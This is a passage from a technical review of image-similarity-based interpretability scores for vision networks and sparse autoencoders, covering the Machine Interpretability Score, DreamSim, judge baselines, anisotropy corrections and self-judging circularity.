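A year later, Zimmermann and colleagues, now including Klindt, published a version that replaces the hard choice with a probability. This version, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), uses 20 trials per feature and takes all its images from ImageNet's training set.

To build the trials, they rank the photos by how much they activate the feature and take the 200 highest and the 200 lowest. In each group, the 180 most extreme photos become references, nine per trial, and the remaining 20 become queries, one per trial. They spread the references so that every trial has a similar range of activations. The strongly activating queries are therefore the photos ranked 181st to 200th, which are new to the simulated participant but barely less extreme than the references.

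Call the strongly activating references E⁺, the weakly activating ones E⁻, and the two queries q⁺ and q⁻. The judge supplies the similarity of each query to each reference, and s(q, E) is the average similarity of a query to one set. The next step computes how much closer each query is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The gap between the two queries then gives the probability of a correct choice:

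p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

MIS is the average of p over the 20 trials. If the judge can't tell the two queries apart, p is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises with the gap. It is the only free parameter, and Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to human scores for 5% of the features in IMI, or about 38 features. They give its value as 0.16, but the formula can't be right with that value. The gap between two differences of cosine similarities is at most 4, so the probability could not exceed σ(0.64), or about 0.65, yet they report scores of 0.99. Most likely the calculation divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying, which would make those scores possible.

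### A worked trial

For example, a feature might respond to both parrots and rulers, and a test might use three references on each side instead of nine. The strong references show two parrots and a ruler. The correct query shows another ruler, and the wrong one shows a pigeon.

| Query | Parrot 1 | Parrot 2 | Ruler | Average to strong references | Average to weak references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
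| New ruler (correct) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Pigeon | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The rule from 2023 compares the highest values, 0.80 and 0.50, and correctly picks the ruler. The averages to the strong references are tied, because the pigeon looks a bit like two of the images and the ruler looks very much like one. In MIS, the weak references break the tie. Δ is 0.22 for the ruler and 0.10 for the pigeon, a gap of 0.12. Dividing by 0.16 gives 0.75, and σ(0.75) is 0.68. (Multiplying would have given 0.505.)

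Suppose the next trial has a new parrot as the correct query and a cake as the wrong one, and the gap is 0.52. Then p is 0.96 and the average over the two trials is 0.82. Under the 2023 rule, both answers would probably be correct, giving a score of 100%. MIS averages the probabilities, which reflect that one choice was close, so it can still separate features that would all score 100% on a count of correct answers.

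Taking the maximum works well for a feature with several meanings, because a query needs to match only one reference. Averaging penalises such a feature somewhat, but it is less distorted by a single misleading reference.

### DreamSim, a judge tuned on human judgements

MIS uses DreamSim as its judge. DreamSim joins the embeddings of the encoders DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), CLIP, and an open-source version of CLIP. Its developers adjusted the encoders to match people's judgments of which images look alike.

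The developers generated sets of three images with Stable Diffusion, using the same prompt for all three, and asked people which of two images was more similar to the third. They kept about 20,000 sets on which at least six people had answered and all had agreed. Training changed less than 1% of the encoders' parameters, so that the image people chose moved closer to the third and the other moved further away. On sets held back from training, the combined encoders' agreement with people rose from 90.8% before tuning to 96.2% after. Both figures overstate agreement because the developers had removed every set on which people disagreed.

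The choice of training images also affects what DreamSim rates as similar. All three images in a set show the same kind of thing, so people had to judge similarity by details such as pose, colour and layout. Tuning on these answers improved agreement with people on small visual distortions, but reduced it on a dataset where people compared objects from different categories. DreamSim might therefore underrate a feature that responds to an abstract category such as musical instruments. DreamSim is also more sensitive to the foreground than to the background, a bias that *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) also mentions, so it could underrate a feature that responds to sky or blurred foliage.

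Textures seem to be less of a problem. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared DreamSim with LPIPS and with DISTS, another perceptual measure built on an image classifier. A measure should score two crops of one real texture as more alike than a real crop and a generated imitation, and DreamSim did this most consistently of the three.

### Agreement with people

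Zimmermann and colleagues compared MIS with the human scores in IMI and repeated the comparison with LPIPS and DISTS in place of DreamSim. The table shows correlations with human scores, first for individual features and then for averages over a model's features.

| Judge | Individual features | Model averages |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | about 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

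The choice of judge makes a large difference for individual features. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only 0.82 with the human scores, because each score rests on about 30 answers. DreamSim is too close to this limit for the dataset to show whether a newer judge is better. The researchers say testing an improved version might require more human answers.

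The model averages hardly depend on the judge, but they are also an easier test. There are 14 data points for nine models because two models appear in several settings, presumably the easy and hard versions of the human test. Harder queries lower both the human and the simulated scores, so part of the 0.98 probably reflects query difficulty rather than differences between models. The nine models were nearly tied, at around 80% correct with natural photos.

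It isn't clear why DreamSim does better. The reason may be that it was tuned on human judgements of whole images, or that its encoders are much newer than the classifiers behind LPIPS and DISTS and learned from far more data. Scoring the same features with plain CLIP or DINO embeddings, which the comparison doesn't include, would help to separate these explanations. Agreement between DreamSim and CLIP would be weak independent confirmation, because CLIP is one of DreamSim's components. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a study of image generation, reports a correlation of −0.98 between average DreamSim distance and average CLIP similarity across 32 system configurations.

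The most convincing evidence comes from features that were scored before anyone had tested them on people. Zimmermann and colleagues scored features of GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and a ResNet-50, then tested the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from each model on 236 new participants. The high groups averaged an MIS of 0.99 in both models, and the low groups averaged 0.63 and 0.59. People did best on the high groups and worst on the low groups, with randomly chosen features in between, and their accuracy was close to the predicted values. The correlation for these features was 0.85, though choosing features from the extremes tends to raise a correlation.

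This also shows that MIS remains reliable under some selection. If the top 42 of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 features had scored highly because of quirks in DreamSim, people would have struggled with them. Training a network to raise its own MIS would be a much tougher test. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that it could produce models that score very well but are still hard for people to understand.

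### Scoring 70 million features

Once the judge has embedded the photos, MIS needs little more than a pass of the dataset through the judged network. Scoring a whole model takes, on average, less than an hour on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million features in 835 models. Nearly all the models came from a public library, and all were trained or fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photos.

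Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet, published in 2014, scored highest. The best features scored about the same in every model. Most of the difference between models came from the worst features, and in some models a distinct group scored only slightly above 0.5. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower average scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5.

Wider layers scored higher, which fits the idea of superposition, since a layer with more neurons has less need to represent several concepts with the same neuron. The correlation between width and score was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but Zimmermann and colleagues computed it from the averages of only five groups of layers. They also note that other properties, such as depth, may vary with width.

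They also followed a ResNet-50 through training. The average score was above chance even before training began, apparently because many of the network's random features respond to colour. It jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They hypothesise that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a falling score may mean that the features are becoming more complex, and a high score doesn't mean that a feature is useful to the network or represents anything we'd call a concept.

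Sparse autoencoders improved scores much less here than they did with the MonoSemanticity score. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the original neurons averaged 0.912 and the autoencoders scored between about 0.90 and 0.92. In a less interpretable layer of a ResNet-50, the neurons averaged 0.854 and the best autoencoder, with ten times as many features, reached 0.922. Making the autoencoder sparser raised the score from 0.892 with 233 active latents to 0.916 with 99, but the score barely changed between 99 and 35.

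MIS compares neurons and latents on the same number of images, so it avoids the problem of averaging a dense neuron over the whole dataset. The smaller advantage is therefore a more believable estimate of what the autoencoders added in those two layers. It may not hold for CLIP, because these convolutional neurons are probably a stronger baseline than CLIP's residual-stream neurons, and a layer that already scores 0.91 has little room to improve.

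### Prediction and average similarity

MIS is closer to a coherence score than the description of the test suggests. Let T be the average similarity between different strongly activating images, W the average between different weakly activating images, and C the average between a strong image and a weak one. Averaged over many trials, the gap that goes into the probability is:

average gap = T + W − 2C

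T is essentially Clarity, calculated on whole photos. The other two terms are what the simulated test adds.

The C term penalises a feature whose strong and weak images look alike. For example, a feature might respond most to dogs with pointed ears and least to dogs with floppy ears, so that both sets are full of dog portraits. If T and W are 0.70 and C is 0.65, Clarity is 0.70, which is a good score, but the average gap is only 0.10, which gives a probability of about 0.65. Someone relying on overall resemblance would often pick the wrong query, even though the strong images are coherent.

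The W term is higher for a feature whose weak images have something in common. If blue skies suppress a feature, a participant can rule out the query with a blue sky without knowing what the feature responds to. The participant has still learned something real about the feature, which Clarity does not measure.

A judge's baseline similarity has no effect on the gap. Adding 0.4 to every similarity raises T and W by 0.4 each and 2C by 0.8, so the changes cancel. This is an advantage over raw averages, because the similarity between random images varies a lot from judge to judge.

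A feature can do well on MIS without having one meaning, as the parrot-and-ruler feature with a Clarity of 0.49 would. If its weak images have a similarity of 0.1 to one another and to the strong ones, the average gap is about 0.4 and the score is roughly 0.92. A human participant would pass too, by matching a new parrot to the parrots and a new ruler to the rulers. The examples let an observer predict the feature's strongest activations, even though they have no common theme.

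For the latents of a sparse autoencoder, the simulated test may add little to Clarity. A latent is exactly zero on most images, so its 200 "weakest" photos are chosen arbitrarily from the huge number that tie at zero. W is then about the same as the judge's baseline, C is usually close to it, and the gap is roughly Clarity minus the baseline. The problem is worse for very rare latents. If a latent fires on 180 training photos or fewer, all of those photos become references, and the 20 queries that should activate it don't. It would score close to 0.5 even if every photo it fires on showed a parrot. Anyone applying MIS to a wide autoencoder would need to use fewer trials for such latents or leave them out.

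More recent experiments have returned to human participants and asked them to locate a feature in a new image. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) did this with autoencoder features from a range of vision transformers, and found that features from self-supervised and foundation models were consistently less interpretable than features from supervised models. The 835-model ranking can't confirm this, because every model in it had at least some supervised training on ImageNet. A judge that assigns one embedding to a whole image also can't simulate this newer test, because its similarities contain no information about where a feature fires.

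## How scores and rankings change with the judge

Changing the judge can raise or lower all the scores, widen or narrow the differences between them, or reorder the features. Changes in level or spread are a problem when comparing scores from different papers or applying a fixed threshold. A change in order is more serious because it alters which feature or autoencoder counts as better.

The most useful data come from the appendix to the preprint by Pach and colleagues, which gives MS for the same CLIP neurons and latents under two judges, DINOv2 and a smaller CLIP model. The tables cover 60 BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at five layers and six expansion factors.

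### Baseline similarity and anisotropy

Raw CLIP neurons are active on nearly every image, so their MS is roughly the judge's baseline similarity, which is 0.0135 for DINOv2 and about 0.48 for CLIP. Raw SigLIP neurons also average 0.48 under the CLIP judge in all four layers that Pach and colleagues tested.

The shift is large enough to make any fixed threshold meaningless. Suppose you call a feature monosemantic if its MS is above 0.5. The average MS across features is above that threshold in all 60 autoencoders when CLIP is the judge, but it never exceeds 0.23 when DINOv2 is the judge.

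The baseline is high when a judge's embeddings cluster around a few directions. If every embedding is scaled to length 1 and m is their average, the average cosine similarity of two random images is almost exactly |m|², the squared length of m. Embeddings that pointed evenly in all directions would cancel out, and the baseline would be near zero. The figures above imply that m has a length of about 0.12 for DINOv2 and 0.69 for CLIP. So, on average, CLIP embeddings have a large component in common, whatever the images show.

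*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) measured this anisotropy directly for three encoders on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The encoders include BLIP2, another vision-language model, and a small convolutional version of DINOv3.

| Encoder | Average similarity of images | Variance along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
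| CLIP | 0.52 | 7% |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 5% |
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 2% |

They then trained SAEs on CLIP, BLIP2 and DINOv3, and used each network to judge the features of all three. For every network judged, MS was highest with CLIP as the judge, lower with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3. They conclude that anisotropic encoders inflate MS, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that features are more monosemantic.

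Scores seem to depend on the judge, and their level almost has to, since a feature with randomly chosen images would score 0.52 under CLIP and 0.07 under DINOv3. This dependence is easy to miss in practice. When Filus and Pokuciński used each network to judge its own SAEs, CLIP's scored highest in all 18 configurations. A reader who saw only those scores might conclude that CLIP has the most monosemantic latents. The gap between the networks was much smaller under the Tversky score, an alternative measure they proposed that needs no judge.

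Adding 0.4 to every similarity a judge produces wouldn't change how it ranks features, so a high baseline doesn't make CLIP a bad judge. The baseline also depends on the images. CLIP's is 0.48 on ImageNet in one study and 0.52 on Mini-ImageNet in the other, although the two studies may also have used different versions of CLIP. A collection of bird photos would presumably give a higher baseline than either.

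### Spread

Scores have less room to rise under a judge with a high baseline. A feature can rise from a baseline of 0.01 to 1 under DINOv2, but only from 0.48 to 1 under CLIP, about 53% as far. Differences between features shrink in roughly the same proportion. In the 1,000 pairs of features that Pach and colleagues selected for a user study, the two scores differed by up to 0.9 under DINOv2 and up to about 0.5 under CLIP. Across the 60 SAEs, a rise of 0.10 in average MS under DINOv2 goes with a rise of about 0.046 under CLIP. A gap of 0.02 between two SAEs under CLIP therefore corresponds to a gap of about 0.04 under DINOv2.

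Raw neurons go the other way. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.0002 to 0.0004 under DINOv2, depending on the layer, and 0.004 to 0.008 under CLIP, which is about 20 times as large. Anisotropy probably explains this too. Average the embeddings of all images, weighted by the neuron's activations, and call the result m + d, where d is the shift from the plain average. With many images, MS is approximately:

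|m + d|² = |m|² + 2 m·d + |d|²

The |d|² term reflects how coherent a feature's images are, because it is large when they differ from the average image in the same way. The 2 m·d term depends only on whether the feature favours images that are typical for the judge. A raw neuron gives similar weight to all images, so d is small and |d|² is even smaller. When m is long, the 2 m·d term is then much larger than |d|². If CLIP gives one raw neuron a score of 0.50 and another 0.47, the difference may reflect how typical their images are far more than how coherent they are.

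### The order of autoencoders

The table shows the average MS of the SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP's last layer.

| Expansion factor | BatchTopK, DINOv2 judge | BatchTopK, CLIP judge | Matryoshka, DINOv2 judge | Matryoshka, CLIP judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
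| 16 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Scores follow the same broad pattern under each judge, rising with SAE width to a peak at an expansion factor of about 4 and then falling. The ranking of the widest and narrowest SAEs depends on the judge. For BatchTopK, the widest SAE scores slightly higher than the narrowest under DINOv2 (0.13 against 0.12) and lower under CLIP (0.56 against 0.59).

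The evidence for the DINOv2 side of this reversal is weak. Because of rounding, the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, and the narrow SAE's average has a standard error of about 0.004 because it has only 768 latents. The drop under CLIP is roughly ten standard errors. A fairer summary is that the two SAEs' scores barely differ under DINOv2 but clearly differ under CLIP.

Even the clear difference is small compared with the variation among latents, whose scores under CLIP have a standard deviation of 0.08 in the narrow SAE and 0.10 in the wide one. If the scores were normally distributed, a random latent from the narrow SAE would beat a random latent from the wide one about 59% of the time under CLIP and 48% of the time under DINOv2. The difference between the SAEs matters little to someone choosing a single latent but more to someone deciding which SAE to train, and papers do compare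 SAEs by their average scores.

The choice between SAE types depends more on the judge. Under DINOv2, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs of the same width on the same layer in 25 of 30 comparisons, with four ties. Under CLIP, they win only 15, with seven ties and eight losses. For example, at an expansion factor of 1 on the last layer, the Matryoshka SAE leads by 0.04 under DINOv2, but the two tie at 0.59 under CLIP. At an expansion factor of 64, the Matryoshka SAE has the lower average in all five layers under CLIP, but in only one under DINOv2. Pach and colleagues conclude from the DINOv2 scores that Matryoshka SAEs are superior overall. Under CLIP, this holds for narrow SAEs in the earlier layers and is doubtful elsewhere.

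They describe the patterns under the two judges as very similar, which is fair for the full set of 60 SAEs. The correlation between the two judges' average scores, calculated from rounded figures, is 0.94. But much of that correlation comes from differences between layers. Latents in layer 11 score close to the baseline under both judges, and latents in layer 22 score far above it. Among the 12 SAEs on any one layer, the correlation is between 0.78 and 0.90. The judges agree best on large differences, which fewer people would dispute anyway.

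The tables give the spread between features but not between training runs. Training the same SAE twice from different random seeds might easily change the averages by 0.01. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested this kind of variation in SAEs on language models by comparing four versions of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random seeds and measured at nine points during training. For 15 of the 34 benchmark metrics, less than a tenth of the variance came from differences between the versions. MS on images may be steadier, but a gap of 0.01 between single runs is weak evidence whichever judge is used.

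### The order of individual features

Two judges can agree on average scores but rank individual features differently. The user study by Pach and colleagues, in which people chose the more focused of two sets of images, gives a rough limit on how often this happens. If one judge's scores match the human choice on a share p of the pairs, and the other's on a share q, then both judges must score the same feature higher on a share of at least p + q − 1.

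When the DINOv2 scores in a pair differed by 0.8 to 0.9, both judges always matched the human choice, so they always matched each other. For differences of 0.5 to 0.6, they must have agreed on at least 80% of pairs. This minimum falls to 45% for differences of 0.2 to 0.3 and to 16% for differences below 0.1, but the true agreement could be much higher. The study's benchmark includes both judges' scores for every feature in the 1,000 pairs, so anyone could calculate the rank correlation directly.

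The order changes more in a study of attention heads, the parallel units that move information between image patches in a transformer. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) wanted to find and suppress the heads that make CLIP read text, so that it would still recognize a cat with the word "goose" pasted over it. They trained a variant of an SAE with a separate set of latents for each head, and averaged the Clarity of each head's latents. They expected text-reading heads to have low Clarity, because images that contain the same word may otherwise have little in common.

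To check the ranking, they measured each head's causal effect in separate tests with misleading text. They also tried to break the ranking by adding text or other overlays to the images used for scoring. The table shows the rank correlation between the Clarity ranking and the causal effects for two CLIP models, the smaller B/16 and the larger H/14.

| Added to the images | B/16, CLIP judge | B/16, DINOv2 judge | H/14, CLIP judge | H/14, DINOv2 judge |
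|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| One word | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Words from a set of 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Words from a set of 100 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| An overlay without text | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

With five repeated words overlaid on the images, the ranking from the CLIP judge becomes nearly useless for the small model and entirely useless for the large one, while the ranking from DINOv2 remains useful. Both judges scored the same sets of activating images, so the sets still contained the information, and the CLIP embeddings lost it. Presumably the repeated words make the CLIP embeddings of unrelated images more alike, so their similarities reflect which words the images share. Overlays without text do little harm, which suggests that the problem is text rather than clutter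 in general.

Liu and colleagues produced this failure on purpose, and on clean images the CLIP judge does slightly better than DINOv2 for both models. The experiment still matters for ordinary image collections, because watermarks and captions are common on the web. It also shows that a ranking can look very stable and still depend on the judge. On clean images, the CLIP-based ranking barely changes when they retrain the small model's SAEs from new random seeds (rank correlations of 0.989 or higher), and it changes little when they draw a new sample of one or two thousand images (0.90 or higher).

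These figures don't determine how well the two judges' rankings agree. If one ranking correlates at 0.61 with the causal effects and the other at 0.52, the correlation between the rankings could be anywhere from −0.36 to 0.99.

### Subtracting the baseline

The simplest correction subtracts the baseline b and divides by the room above it:

corrected score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

A feature with randomly chosen images then scores about 0 under any judge, and one with identical images scores 1. The averages for the raw neurons, 0.0135 and 0.481, can serve as baselines for the last layer.

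| SAE on the last layer | DINOv2, corrected | CLIP, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, factor 1 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| BatchTopK, factor 4 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| BatchTopK, factor 64 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka, factor 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Matryoshka, factor 4 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Matryoshka, factor 64 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The correction removes most of the gap between the judges' scores. Raw scores for the same SAE differ by at least 0.39, while corrected scores differ by at most about 0.10. The correction also makes gains easier to compare across judges. When the factor increases from 1 to 4, the Matryoshka score under DINOv2 rises by 0.07, both raw and corrected. Under CLIP, the raw score rises by 0.03 and the corrected score by 0.06.

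The correction can't change the order of the SAEs under a given judge, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. BatchTopK with an expansion factor of 64 still beats BatchTopK with a factor of 1 under DINOv2 and still loses to it under CLIP. The correction also doesn't make the judges' scales fully equivalent. In layer 11, a BatchTopK SAE with an expansion factor of 4 has a corrected score of 0.03 under DINOv2 and 0.09 under CLIP.

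The bottom of the scale also still differs between judges after correction. The average similarity of a large set of images can't fall much below zero, so for large sets the lowest corrected score is about −0.01 under DINOv2 and about −0.93 under CLIP. Small sets can go lower. The lowest-scoring latent in the widest Matryoshka SAE on the last layer scores −0.12 under DINOv2 and 0.09 under CLIP. After correction, these scores become −0.14 and −0.75. The CLIP score then looks far worse, although neither is very informative about the latent's meaning.

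The correction also magnifies errors. A rounding error of 0.005 in a CLIP score becomes about 0.01. With a judge whose baseline was 0.95, it would become 0.1.

### Centring, whitening and random image sets

Centring addresses the problem earlier, in the embeddings. You subtract the average embedding m from every image's embedding, which removes the component that all images share, and then compute the cosine similarities as usual.

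It is closely related to subtracting the baseline. Suppose that all of a feature's images have the same dot product c with m, and that their average similarity to one another is S. After centring, the average similarity is:

(S − 2c + b) / (1 − 2c + b)

Over the whole dataset, c averages b. If a feature's images are typical, c = b and the formula reduces to the simple correction, (S − b)/(1 − b). The two methods differ when a feature fires on images that are unusually close to the average or unusually far from it.

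Suppose a judge has a baseline of 0.5. Feature A fires on typical images, with c = 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.70. Feature B fires on unusual images, perhaps microscope slides, with c = 0.4 and an average similarity of 0.65.

| Feature | Raw score | Baseline subtracted | Embeddings centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, typical images | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B, unusual images | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

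Feature B has the lower raw score because its images lack some of what typical images share. Centring corrects for this and reverses the ranking.

This might explain part of the disagreement about wide SAEs. Many of their latents fire on very few images, and if those images tend to be odd, an anisotropic judge such as CLIP would give those latents lower scores. DINOv2 has a much shorter m, so it would lower their scores very little. Scoring the same SAEs with centred CLIP embeddings would test this hypothesis. The benchmark of Pach and colleagues includes the activations for all 50,000 validation images and the human choices, so one could also check whether centring brings the scores closer to those choices.

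Centring leaves some anisotropy. Filus and Pokuciński found that a single direction accounts for 7% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings and 2% in DINOv3's. These embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an equal share would be well under 1%. Whitening removes this imbalance by rotating the centred embeddings to their main directions of variation and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then contributes equally to the similarity on average.

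Whitening the encoder's embeddings may go too far, because it gives every direction equal influence. A direction can have a large variance because it separates animals from vehicles, while one with a tiny variance may be mostly noise. Removing or shrinking only the few directions with the largest variance would be safer. Either change effectively creates a new judge, so evidence that people agree with the original cosine similarities may not apply to it.

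Both methods also depend on the image pool. If every image in the pool shows a bird, centring subtracts what the judge encodes about birds in general. A latent that fires for all birds would then score about zero, although it would score well against a varied pool. The simple correction has the same problem, because the baseline for an all-bird pool already includes the resemblance between birds.

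Another approach compares each feature with random sets of images. Yan and colleagues built a version of this into their scores by comparing pairs of top images with pairs of random ones. A more thorough version would draw many random sets the same size as the feature's own set, score them with the same judge, and report how many standard deviations the feature's score is above their average. This adjusts for both the level and the spread of the judge's scores. It can also change how features rank, because the random sets can match each feature's number of images.

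The number of standard deviations by which a feature's score exceeds the baseline is a slightly different measure from coherence, because it also depends on the number of images. Suppose the scores of random sets have a standard deviation of 0.05 for sets of 5 images and 0.005 for sets of 500. A feature that scores 0.05 above the baseline is one standard deviation above it with 5 images and ten with 500. The larger set gives much stronger evidence that the feature's images have something in common, but the images are no more alike. The number of standard deviations is therefore good for discarding features whose scores could be due to chance, and the corrected score is better for ranking the rest.

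The Machine Interpretability Score subtracts one similarity from another, which cancels the judge's baseline similarity but not the spread of its similarities. A judge whose similarities fall in a narrow range gives smaller gaps between the two queries, and therefore probabilities closer to 0.5, so each judge needs its own value of the constant α.

### The effect of the judged network

In one comparison, changing the judge affects the level of the score far more than changing the judged network does. Under the CLIP judge, a BatchTopK SAE with an expansion factor of 4 averages 0.61 on CLIP's last layer and 0.62 on SigLIP's. Switching the judge to DINOv2 lowers the CLIP figure to 0.19.

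The published version of the study includes a similar comparison with DINOv2 as the judge. Pach and colleagues report the score of the best Matryoshka latent for CLIP, SigLIP, WebSSL (trained on images alone) and AIMv2 (trained on images and text). With an expansion factor of 1, SigLIP scores highest at 0.83 and AIMv2 lowest at 0.59. With a factor of 4, WebSSL scores highest at 0.92, and AIMv2 is close behind at 0.85. The raw neurons score 0.01 in every network. Ranking networks by their single best latents gives results that change too easily to mean much, but in all four networks the best latent scores higher than the raw neurons.

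*ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng, ICML 2026) attributes much more to the judged network. The researchers trained 60 SAEs on five vision transformers of the same size and scored them on seven metrics. The choice of network explained over 90% of the variance on three metrics and over 60% on five. The SAE's settings mattered more than the network only for reconstruction error. In the most extreme case, SAEs trained on a masked autoencoder showed no more spatial structure than chance, while those trained on the other four networks showed strong structure. Gohil and colleagues conclude that results from SAEs on a single network often reflect the network more than the SAE.

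How far this applies to coherence scores depends on which metrics use a judge. Reconstruction error doesn't need one, and neither does a test of whether the network still performs its task with the SAE in place. For a metric based on embeddings, the 90% would reflect differences between the networks alone only if one outside encoder judged all five. If each network supplies its own embeddings, changing the network also changes the judge, and the variance mixes the two effects. Including an unusual network in the comparison also raises the network's share of the variance, while a wider range of SAE settings lowers it.

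A difference between judges can be mistaken for a large difference between the networks being judged. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained six kinds of SAE on DINOv2 and on VideoMAE, an encoder trained on video. When each network judged its own SAEs, the averages were 0.32 to 0.37 for DINOv2 and about 0.97 for VideoMAE. When CLIP judged them all, every average was 0.67 or 0.68. Whether an SAE was trained on DINOv2 or VideoMAE explains 99.8% of the variance in the twelve reported averages when the networks judge their own SAEs, but only about 20% when CLIP judges them.

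For each network, both judges rank the six SAEs in the same order, apart from ties. Some of the gaps in score are as small as 0.001, but both judges scored the same trained SAEs, so random variation in training can't explain a difference between their rankings. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that MS supports comparisons within a network but not between networks. They also describe the two networks' features as equally monosemantic under CLIP. This is less certain, because the videos mostly show hands handling objects, and random clips may already be very similar under CLIP. If random clips score 0.65, a score of 0.68 means the features of both networks are barely more coherent than chance.

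Judging a network with a different encoder makes scores comparable across networks only if every network has the same judge. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) computed MS for SAEs on three networks, using a standard vision transformer as the judge for DINOv2, SigLIP for the vision transformer, and DINOv2 for SigLIP. Comparisons between SAEs on the same network are sound under this arrangement. But if SigLIP's SAEs score lower than the vision transformer's, the cause could be either SigLIP's latents or DINOv2's low baseline. Scoring every network with every judge would separate these causes, and it takes little compute because each judge has to embed the images only once.

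## Circularity and shared biases between judge and judged network

The judge has often learned from similar images, and with a similar objective, to the network it scores. In the extreme case, a network judges its own features. Either way, a feature can score well because the judge groups images in the same way as the network being judged, even if people would group them differently.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) split each neuron of a vision network into "subunits" whose activations add up exactly to the neuron's. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers, networks that generate images from text. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added MS to the training objective of SAEs. The table shows which network judged which in these and three other studies.

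| Study | Judged network | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP and SigLIP | DINOv2, with a smaller CLIP as a second judge |
| Qin and colleagues | Sparse versions of CLIP | OpenAI's original CLIP |
| Xu and colleagues | Two diffusion transformers | DINOv3, with SigLIP 2 as a second judge |
| Filus and Pokuciński, main comparison | DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2 | Each network for its own SAEs |
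| Bağcı and colleagues, main score | DINOv2 and other networks | The judged network itself |
| Bağcı and colleagues, extra scores | DINOv2 | CLIP |
| Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues | CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a supervised vision transformer | Not named, probably the judged network itself |

Bağcı and colleagues chose self-judging because they wanted to measure how well a method separates the concepts that a network already encodes. This choice makes sense for comparing ways of splitting one network, but a network can also separate images by properties that no person would recognise.

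### A network that judges itself

Suppose a feature's activation is the component of an image's embedding along some direction w, and the same embeddings supply the similarities. Take two images that activate the feature strongly. Scale their embeddings to length 1, and let each have a component a along w:

u₁ = a·w + r₁ and u₂ = a·w + r₂

The remainders r₁ and r₂ are at right angles to w, so the cosine similarity is:

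u₁ · u₂ = a² + r₁ · r₂

If the remainders are unrelated, r₁ · r₂ averages zero and the similarity is about a², or 0.36 when a = 0.6. The calculation doesn't depend on what w represents, which could be parrots or a combination of image statistics that nobody could name.

Not every direction scores well. If embeddings with 768 dimensions point evenly in all directions, their components along a random direction have a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. Out of 50,000 images, the ten largest components average about 3.8 standard deviations, so their average, a, is about 0.14 and the similarity is about 0.02.

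Real embeddings spread their variance less evenly across directions. If a direction holds a share v of the total variance, the same reasoning gives a similarity of about 3.8² × v, or 14v, among the top ten images. Filus and Pokuciński measured a share of 2% for DINOv3's main direction. A feature along that direction would therefore score about 0.29 with DINOv3 as the judge, against a baseline of 0.07. Self-judging thus favours the directions along which images vary most, whether or not people can name them.

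The uneven variance also raises the scores of random directions. A random direction has a small component along each high-variance direction, so its top images tend to lie far out along those directions too, which makes their remainders related. For centred embeddings, the expected similarity is about 14 times the sum of the squared variance shares. With 768 equal shares, this gives 0.02 again. CLIP's main direction holds 7% of the variance, so it alone contributes 14 × 0.07², or about 0.07. Measuring how random directions score is therefore safer than assuming that they score close to zero.

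The circularity is strongest when a method builds its features by clustering. If m is the average of a cluster's embeddings, each scaled to length 1, then the average squared distance from an embedding to m is 1 − |m|². For a large cluster, |m|² is almost exactly the average similarity between its members, so a method that minimises these distances also maximises the self-judged coherence of its clusters. An SAE with one active latent per image does something close to this, so a high self-judged score would mostly show that its training worked.

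### What happens when other judges score the same features

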